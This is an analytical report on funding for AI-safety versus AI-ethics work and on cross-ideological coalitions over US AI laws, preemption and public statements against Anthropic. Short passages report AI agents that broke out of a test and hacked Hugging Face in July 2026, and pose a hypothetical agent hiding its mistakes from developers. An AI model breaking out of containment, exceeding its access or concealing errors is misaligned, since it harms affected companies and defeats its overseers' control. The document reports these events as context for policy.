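Much of the money for research on advanced AI then came from donors particularly interested in it, such as Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Krakovna thought these donors were unlikely to fund work unrelated to advanced systems, and so were not taking money away from present problems. She described "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". The two kinds of research also attracted different people. People who cared most about social justice would probably study algorithmic bias, and those who cared most about the long-term future would probably study superintelligence.

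Krakovna did see competition for media attention, but she thought alarmist articles about superintelligence had done so much harm that she would have been happy for journalists to write about current systems instead.

The two communities' funding pools were roughly comparable in size in the mid-2010s. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Open Philanthropy began granting tens of millions that year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). By 2017, an AI ethics initiative linking MIT and Harvard had raised $26 million from donors including the Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation.

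### What each side receives now

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. It more than doubled its commitments in 2025 and expects to more than double them again in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for applicants and donors, estimates the giving of 12 other funders. It also describes the Alignment Project, in which Britain's AI Security Institute pools money with companies and donors.

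The largest new fund for AI's effects on society is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations launched in October 2025. Its priorities are democracy, education, culture, work and security, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. "Security" here includes driverless cars and automated lending decisions. In Europe, 18 funders have backed a smaller fund whose grantees campaign against discrimination and biometric surveillance, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*.

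Some funding covers both concerns. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has an "AI resilience" programme that covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, human control of AI models and AI's effects on young people, according to its *Resilience in the age of AI*. It has also set aside money to study AI's economic effects, according to Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, and funds community groups, which are listed in its *Supporting Communities* (2026). OpenAI has promised to help American operators of essential services defend themselves against cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026).

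| Main concern | Funder | What the money covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Coefficient Giving | Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168m (2024), $351m (2025), over $1bn expected (2026) |
| Catastrophe | 11 other private funders | AI safety, as Manifund estimates it | about $157m (2025), about $600m expected (2026) |
| Catastrophe | Alignment Project | Alignment research | over £27m in total |
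| Both | OpenAI Foundation | AI resilience | about $250m expected (2026) |
| Both | OpenAI | Cyberdefence | $1bn promised (2026) |
| Present effects | OpenAI Foundation | Economic effects of AI | $250m announced (2026) |
| Present effects | OpenAI Foundation | Community groups | $50m (2026) |
| Present effects | Humanity AI | Five areas of social impact | $500m over five years from late 2025 |
| Present effects | European AI & Society Fund | Rights and public-interest work | €10m pledged |
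| Either | Public research councils | Academic research | no reliable total |
| Either | AI companies | Their own safety and ethics staff | no reliable total |

Adding these rows together would give a misleading total. Some dollars appear twice, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of its own. Several of the 2026 figures are only plans. Manifund's $200 million estimate for Longview Philanthropy comes from hiring material that Longview has since taken down.

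Coefficient Giving's own figures count commitments, some of which run for years, such as $68 million over three years for the research group Epoch AI. This may be why they are hard to reconcile with a forecast from its chief executive, Alexander Berger. He expects the organisation to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, about half of it to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Taken together, the figures would leave nothing for biosecurity, to which the organisation has already committed more than $150 million this year.

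Funding estimates depend just as much on definitions. For 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding at $63.6 million, while the organisation itself reports $168 million. The larger figure includes security and field-building, and the public grants database that outsiders use leaves out some grants.

On the other side, Humanity AI's $500 million includes a shared fund and grants that each foundation makes separately. As with climate aid, some of that money may go to work the foundations would have supported anyway. According to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), the shared fund's first awards totaled $8 million, including $500,000 each for groups such as AI Now and the Distributed AI Research Institute.

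The biggest gap in the table is company spending. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated very roughly that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Companies also give goods and services that are hard to price. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years.

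Even so, these problems are too small to explain the funding gap between the two sides. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, while Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for one new alignment research organisation, Resolution. Private funders expect to give more than ten times as much to work on catastrophic AI risk in 2026 as Humanity AI and the European fund give to work on social impacts. The ratio falls to about four if the OpenAI Foundation's money for economic research and community groups counts as funding for work on present harms and the foundation spends all of it this year.

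### Would the money have gone to present harms?

A large gap doesn't prove displacement. As in the biodefence dispute, what matters is how much the other work would have received otherwise.

Coefficient Giving's other main causes include global health and farm animal welfare. If it had never taken up AI, most of the money would probably have gone to malaria prevention or similar work, and hardly any to audits of hiring software. Humanity AI's founders mostly support the arts, education, labour and democracy, and would have been just as unlikely to pay for alignment research. Krakovna's account of the donors therefore still looks right, though it has to be judged by what funders usually support because nobody can observe what they would have done.

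There is little sign of funders switching sides either. MacArthur moved from a catastrophic risk towards near-term harm when it left nuclear security and later helped found Humanity AI, but nothing indicates that leaving the first field freed the money for the second. A few donors support both kinds of work. The Packard Foundation, another founder of Humanity AI, has given $450,000 to the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where leading scientists discuss how to reduce AI risks, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The foundation listed the 2026 portion under democracy and rights. The Omidyar Network helped fund the 2017 ethics initiative, shared a grantee with Open Philanthropy, and bought a stake in Anthropic.

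Coefficient Giving has widened its AI work a little. In 2026 it offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

Funding for both communities has also risen at the same time. Ten foundations launched Humanity AI in the same year that Coefficient Giving doubled its spending on AI. This counts against a simple trade-off, but the success of chatbots gave both groups of donors a reason to spend more, and money for present harms might have grown even faster without the competition. Each community's share of the money has clearly changed since 2018, because funding for one grew much more than funding for the other.

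Relabelling could hide some displacement. If groups that study present harms began describing the same projects as work on catastrophe, the totals would show safety research growing when it hadn't. Applicants have a reason to adjust their wording because the two communities' funders ask for different things. Schmidt Sciences has renamed its AI safety programme "Science of Trustworthy AI", a phrase that either community could use. Comparing the same groups' grant applications over several years would show how common relabelling is.

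The separate-pools argument is weakest for donors who haven't yet decided what they care about, and there will soon be many of them. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many employees will also become rich enough to make large donations, though they can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Global health and animal welfare charities already hope to receive some of this money. The two AI communities would be competing for it with each other and with other causes.

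Krakovna's 2018 claim that the "brain drain" into advanced AI safety was negligible has held up less well. BlueDot now pays people up to $200,000 to move into AI safety or biosecurity full time, and Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries to compete for talent. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation about it. It mentions wanting mathematicians and staff at AI companies, so most of the people who move may come from mathematics and industry. A survey of people who took career grants could show how many would otherwise have worked on AI ethics.

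### How funders steer research

A funder can change what researchers study without reducing anyone else's funding. Suppose a university team wants to know whether an AI agent that handles benefit claims hides its mistakes. To win a grant for catastrophic risk, the team might test in a simulation whether more capable agents deceive their developers. To win one from a social-impact fund, it might interview caseworkers about who should be able to overturn the agent's decisions. The team would publish different findings and train its students in different methods depending on the grant.

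Funders openly shape the agenda through calls for proposals. Project Tailwind, Coefficient Giving's programme for founders of new AI safety organisations, automatically filters out ideas unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a $10 million call about countries other than the United States and China, has a section on what it won't fund. Funders can also take more control of the agenda by closing a call. Coefficient Giving ended its open round on AI governance in January 2026 so that staff could spend more time looking for gaps they considered critical, according to its notice, as reproduced by Granted AI, a site for grant applicants.

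Humanity AI (2026) limited its $10 million open call to education, work and culture, leaving out two of its own five priorities. It favours projects that use open-weight models, which anyone can download. That preference could put off safety researchers who worry about the misuse of such models.

Funders' habits also influence which methods seem worth learning. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) points out that past grants, including those from the Alignment Project, mainly went to technical alignment work. Studies with human participants cost more and need ethical approval, so a grant designed for computer experiments discourages them even if its rules allow them. This affects both communities, since safety researchers also need to know how people respond to AI.

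Funding affects students and young researchers through fellowships and jobs. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all that year, averaging about $7,200. A grant of that size can pay for a first project, and someone who completes one in AI safety will find many more openings there than in a field with a tenth of the money. The Future of Life Institute, meanwhile, has paused its PhD fellowship this year while it reassesses the programme.

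Ethics researchers also have a problem with influential funders. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) examined computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, and found that 58% of those who worked on AI ethics looked to large technology companies for money. The figure leaves out lawyers and sociologists, and it includes professors with only a slight interest in ethics, because one relevant paper since 2015 was enough to count. But the paper's explanation of how influence works applies to any donor. If applicants and funders disagree about what ethics is, applicants will adjust their plans to suit the funder, even if the funder doesn't intend it.

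### Dependence on a few fortunes

Leclerc says in *Closing the Gap* that universities, government agencies and foundations each give smaller amounts to AI ethics, while AI safety is "almost entirely funded by two people's money". This is an exaggeration, though a smaller one than it sounds, since Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, accounted for about 72% of the 2025 giving that Manifund lists. Filippa Lentzos had made a similar complaint about the same funder's influence on biosecurity.

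The share should fall to about 54% in 2026. However, much of the new money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, so the field is becoming less dependent on a Facebook fortune and more on AI companies. TNW warns that if future grants depend on the value of AI shares, a crash would cut the budget for outside investigations of AI companies, perhaps just when the companies were also cutting corners. One such investigation took place after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that investigated, had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

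Berger replied that governments move too slowly to build the necessary safeguards and that the companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. He also said that Coefficient Giving was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". By default, it donates any shares it gets from investing in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the policies its grantees propose. His points about governments and companies are good reasons for private donors to pay for this work, and donating the shares addresses one conflict of interest. But his reply doesn't address the complaint that one organisation's judgement decides so much of what gets studied.

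More funders would help with that. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to a new fund in September 2026. Some research groups also have several backers. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's main supporters. But Moskovitz has since joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its second donor, and provided $29 million of the $63 million it recommended in its main 2026 round.

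## How groups with different reasons back the same AI demands

The AI safety and AI ethics communities can raise money separately, but they need allies to change the law because neither is close to a majority. In 2025 and 2026, groups from both communities joined unions, churches, parents' organisations and politicians of both American parties in campaigns on AI. These partners often backed the same demand for very different reasons, and some thought their partners' main worry was misguided.

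### Agreeing on a demand without agreeing on why

In 1986 the sociologist David Snow and three colleagues described several ways a movement can connect its frame to the concerns of possible supporters. Two of these ways are common in AI campaigns.

Frame bridging links groups that already see a problem in compatible ways but have no ties to one another. A parents' group may want companies to answer for chatbots that harm children, while a safety group wants them to answer for models that escape control. Both think companies release products too early, so an organiser may only need to introduce them. In frame extension, a movement takes up a concern outside its original purpose to attract people who care about it, as when a group founded to prevent extinction starts campaigning about jobs. Like other kinds of widening, extension carries the risk that the new concern will push out the old one.

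The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases where people accept the same outcome without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, one person may want to protect an endangered species out of duty to nature and another because it might yield a medicine. In 2021 Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI, proposing that people worried about present systems and people worried about future ones could support the same policies without resolving their deeper disagreement.

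Sunstein also discussed the reverse situation, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. For example, a nurses' union and a safety researcher may both agree that "humans must stay in control of AI." The union may take this to mean that a nurse can overrule the hospital's software, and the researcher may take it to mean that nobody should build a machine that can resist being switched off. People who agree only on the principle may start to disagree once someone drafts a bill.

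### When a joint bill passes

Suppose a legislature has 100 members. Thirty care mainly about present harms and want audits of hiring software. Another 30 care mainly about catastrophe and want safety tests for the most advanced models. The other 40 oppose both proposals. Neither proposal can pass with 30 votes, but a bill that combines them could get 60.

Whether the two blocs back a joint law depends on how much each dislikes the other's demand. Suppose each bloc values its own demand at 10 and no new law at 0. In the first case, each bloc considers the other's demand a minor nuisance and values it at −3. In the second, the catastrophe bloc asks for a ban on training larger models instead of safety tests. The present-harms bloc values the ban at −14 because it thinks a ban would protect the biggest companies from competition.

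| Joint bill | Value to present-harms bloc | Value to catastrophe bloc | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits and safety tests | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 60 |
| Audits and a ban on larger models | 10 − 14 = −4 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 30 |

The first bill passes because both blocs prefer it to nothing. The second fails because the present-harms bloc would rather have no law.

Real blocs are rarely unanimous. The first bill needs 51 votes, so it can lose at most nine. If six members of one bloc oppose it because of the safety tests and four members of the other oppose it because of the audits, the bill fails with 50 votes, even though most members of both blocs support it.

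Opponents can also try to split the coalition. Suppose the other 40 members offer to vote for safety tests if the catastrophe bloc drops the audits. That deal is worth 10 to the catastrophe bloc, compared with 7 for the joint bill. The coalition holds only if each bloc prefers the joint bill to the best offer anyone else makes, or expects to need its partner again later.

Blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, because people who vote against a bill don't have to agree on what should replace it. Their reasons can even contradict one another. The AI coalitions' biggest success so far was in blocking legislation.

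### The fight over state AI laws

In spring 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The proposal was a form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Technology companies had complained about facing different rules in different states.

Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. It included state legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive campaign group, led a coalition of more than 140 organisations and worked with Encode, an AI safety campaign group, to track senators' votes. The Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals also opposed the moratorium, according to The Markup (2025). So did the House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy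 arm, both well to the right, as Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reported.

Their reasons had little in common. Common Sense Media (2025) wanted to protect children, and objected that states would have to choose between safety laws and broadband money. The Daily Herald reported that parents whose children had died from online harms appealed directly to senators. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a House Republican, cared about the powers of the states and celebrated the result: "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now".

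Supporters of the moratorium tried to split this coalition. Senator Ted Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican worried about children's safety and privacy, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. But PBS News reported that even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Maria Cantwell, a Democratic senator, said the deal "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium.

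On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. The margin exaggerates the coalition's strength, because Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted for removal once he had lost. Only Thom Tillis, who opposed the wider bill, voted against removal. A few days earlier, the moratorium's opponents were still trying to secure the votes of every Democrat and the four Republicans they needed.

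Preemption failed again that December, when Republican leaders tried to add it to the annual defence bill. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* listed child-safety groups, AI safety advocates, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders among its opponents. They all objected to blocking state laws without putting a strong federal law in their place. MacKenzie, in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, also credited faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers with helping to defeat it.

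These victories protected state laws from Congress but not from the president. On 11 December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. He also cut off some broadband money for states with "onerous" ones, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. xAI and the Justice Department sued Colorado over its AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced the law with a weaker version before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

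### An offer to the safety groups

The coalition faced a harder test in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that combined rules on catastrophic risk with a three-year block on state laws about developing AI models. Large developers would have to publish how they assess and manage dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Breaking the safety rules could cost them up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

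Unlike Cruz's deal, which was aimed at people worried about children, this draft offered something to people worried about catastrophe. Two of their groups rejected it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophe and loss of control, but pointed out that some states already did far more on "child safety and consumer protections". Unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

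The safety groups probably had reasons besides loyalty to their partners. The draft would also have overridden state laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, and Steinhauser thought its protections were too weak. The groups might accept a better offer. Still, it matters that a group concerned mainly with advanced AI defended laws about children when it could have argued only about its own subject.

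Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could keep their protections for minors and their rules for companies that use AI. In November, Trahan released a summary of a new version that would preserve state laws stronger than the federal one.

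That is the most substantial concession opponents of preemption have won from the lawmakers behind a federal bill, but it isn't law, and Trahan has not published the full text. The campaign may not deserve all the credit, because Democrats will control the House from January 2027. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, still wants a single national standard. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. That estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI and how productive it would make them.

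### From a ban on superintelligence to 33 principles

Coalitions are easier to build against something than for it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The preamble listed concerns including lost jobs, lost freedoms, national security threats and human extinction, so people could sign without choosing among them.

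Early signatories included Bengio, Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the 2023 statement on extinction but did not sign this one, probably because it called for them to stop work on what they were trying to build, while the earlier statement called only for making the risk a priority. The new demand was much more specific, but it didn't say who would decide whether scientists had agreed.

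The institute then helped to build a broader programme. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced a declaration of 33 principles, which participants wrote at several workshops and ratified in New Orleans. The principles call for labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives responsible for some of the worst harms. Supporters included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the parents' group Parents RISE! Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio, who had already signed the call for a ban, also endorsed the declaration.

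The Future of Life Institute was founded to reduce extreme risks from technology, so for the institute this was frame extension. It also launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five states, to promote state laws that protect safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Two of the campaign's subjects, jobs and children, had done best in tests of AI messages.

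The unions had their own reasons. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous". But the AFL-CIO also wants new AI technology that creates good union jobs, so it has no obvious reason to want development to stop. *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), by the campaign group Ekō, asked the public to sign the same declaration mainly because of surveillance, addictive products, propaganda and higher energy bills.

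In polling on the principles, 83% of Americans agreed that "Humanity must remain in control of AI". Agreement on such a general principle is weak evidence of support for any particular law.

### Who stayed out of the declaration

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays 42 supporting organisations. They include safety groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI, and groups that work mainly on present harms, such as Public Citizen and the Center for Countering Digital Hate. AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Data & Society, three of the best-known research organisations in AI ethics, are not among them. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and runs the Signal Foundation, endorsed the declaration as an individual.

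The AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Data & Society may be missing from the declaration because they refused, were busy or nobody asked them, but all three were already working with other allies. AI Now published a separate joint statement in 2025, which the other two signed. Ekō signed both that statement and the declaration, so the two coalitions overlap.

A letter about workers brought labour and ethics groups together with AI safety groups. In Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), unions and their allies asked Congress to protect employees from discrimination and other harms when employers use AI. Data & Society, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed, and the Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter had gone to Congress. The signatories could support this demand whatever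 they believed about extinction. Safety groups supported a demand about present harms in this case, but there is less sign of ethics research organisations supporting demands about catastrophe.

Some opponents in Silicon Valley and the White House objected to the Future of Life Institute itself, accusing it of "doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China, according to Dawn (2026).

The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a more permanent body, followed the declaration. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, a chief executive, and a steering committee that includes the Future of Life Institute, the Omidyar Network and Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The coalition plans to coordinate policy work, test campaign messages and help countries other than the United States and China to cooperate on AI. This gives members a way to act together after the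 publicity fades. Their shared aim of making AI "safe, democratized, and fair" is very general, so a better test of the coalition will be whether members support a bill that does more for some of them than for others.

### One demand from YouTube

The *#TeamHuman* campaign of October 2026 made a single demand, "slow down AI", whereas the declaration set out 33 principles. It asked governments to agree on a global slowdown, track the specialised chips used to train advanced models, and create an international watchdog like the one that inspects nuclear sites. YouTube creators led the campaign, and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels that autumn.

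The creators gave different reasons for signing. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cited the AI models that broke out of a test and hacked a company in July 2026. Lindsay Nikole wanted to protect the environment and was concerned about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation.

A slowdown would address these concerns to different degrees. It would give researchers more time to learn how to control models like those that escaped, and it might limit the growth in energy use. It would do much less about misinformation, because people can already make convincing misinformation with existing models. Someone who signed because of misinformation might be satisfied with labels on AI-generated videos and lose interest in a slowdown, as some nuclear campaigners probably lost interest in disarmament after the 1963 test ban.

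Team Human advertises that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers, but that number doesn't measure support for the campaign. Many people subscribe to several of the channels, and few subscribers will sign. Answers from lawmakers, or a bill that includes one of the campaign's proposals, would be better evidence of its influence.

### Objections to sharing a platform

Some AI ethics researchers won't join a campaign that relies on claims about extinction, even when they agree with some of its proposals. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the harms of language models, published a reply. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as ways to tell real media from synthetic media. But they thought fearmongering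 and hype about imaginary powerful minds overshadowed these recommendations, and that the letter left out the people AI companies were already harming.

This is a problem for an incompletely theorized agreement, which works only if people can set their reasons aside. Gebru and colleagues thought the stated reason did harm in itself, because it made the companies' products seem more powerful than they were. In the voting example, the harm would come from the speech in favour of the bill, even if a voter disliked nothing in the bill itself. Campaigners can reduce this harm by publishing a demand with no preamble, or by letting each group explain its support separately. The letter about workers avoided the problem by not mentioning extinction.

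Safety advocates worry that a legislature could adopt the popular parts of a long list of demands, such as labels for bots, and ignore the limits on advanced AI. The other groups would then have less reason to keep campaigning, and the safety groups would have helped pass a law that did little about their main concern. A single bill containing both kinds of demand offers some protection, whereas a promise to support each other's bills in turn depends on trust.

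In online discussions, some people who donate to reduce catastrophic risk have argued that praising work on present harms is easy, but funding it requires a separate argument, because the same money could pay for malaria nets or more safety research. They also object to playing down their belief in extinction risk for the sake of an alliance. These donors and people focused on present harms could still vote for the same law, which requires much less of them than funding each other's research.

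### When companies warn about their own products

Some of the most prominent warnings about advanced AI now come from the companies building it. In July 2026, an open letter urged the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who work at leading AI companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders (Fortune, 2026). After Coxon resigned in September, Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction (Fortune, 2026).

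Many critics think these warnings serve the companies. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport called the language of Anthropic's staff "deranged". He argued that when they speak of AI killing everyone, they mean one kind of system, in which an ordinary program prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out without checking it. Described this way, the danger seems to come from a product that a company has chosen to build.

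A company can sincerely believe its warning and still benefit from it. Hubinger, for instance, also admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, which would be a strange thing to say purely as advertising. But companies may gain from such frankness if it persuades governments to trust their advice. Their lobbying is better evidence of their motives than their tone. The critics have a strong case if a company warns of extinction in public but asks lawmakers to remove audits or penalties from a bill, and a much weaker one if it supports binding rules that would slow its own work.

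A call for an AI slowdown looks more respectable if the people building AI join it. But their support may put off unions and ethics researchers who see AI companies as the problem.

### The statement against Anthropic

Distrust of Anthropic brought together people who disagree about nearly everything else. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

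The signatories included Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the leaders of PauseAI, all of whom fear that advanced AI could kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement of accelerationists who want people to develop AI as fast as possible, also signed. So did Rumman Chowdhury, who works on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a prominent critic of the ideas behind much of the AI safety community. In *‘Not a safe AI company’*, Constantin (2026) quotes Hendrycks as saying that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

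The wording helped them agree. The signatories accuse Anthropic of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation", which an accelerationist can take to mean that Anthropic wants rules that would burden its smaller rivals. The Center for AI Safety made nearly the opposite complaint in its own announcement, saying that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. People can therefore sign because they think Anthropic wants too much regulation or too little.

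Soares gave his own reasons the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), arguing that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would do it less safely has an even greater duty to try to change that situation. An accelerationist probably wouldn't accept this argument, but could still object to one company becoming so powerful.

More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). It did not stop the share sale, which raised a record sum of over $81 billion. The statement might still affect whom governments and job applicants trust, but it is too early to tell.

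The signatories are all targeting Anthropic, but they don't share a goal. If Anthropic stopped trying to build self-improving AI, Soares and Hendrycks would want its rivals to stop too, while Verdon would presumably want them to go faster. A bill to limit such work at every company would probably divide the coalition immediately.
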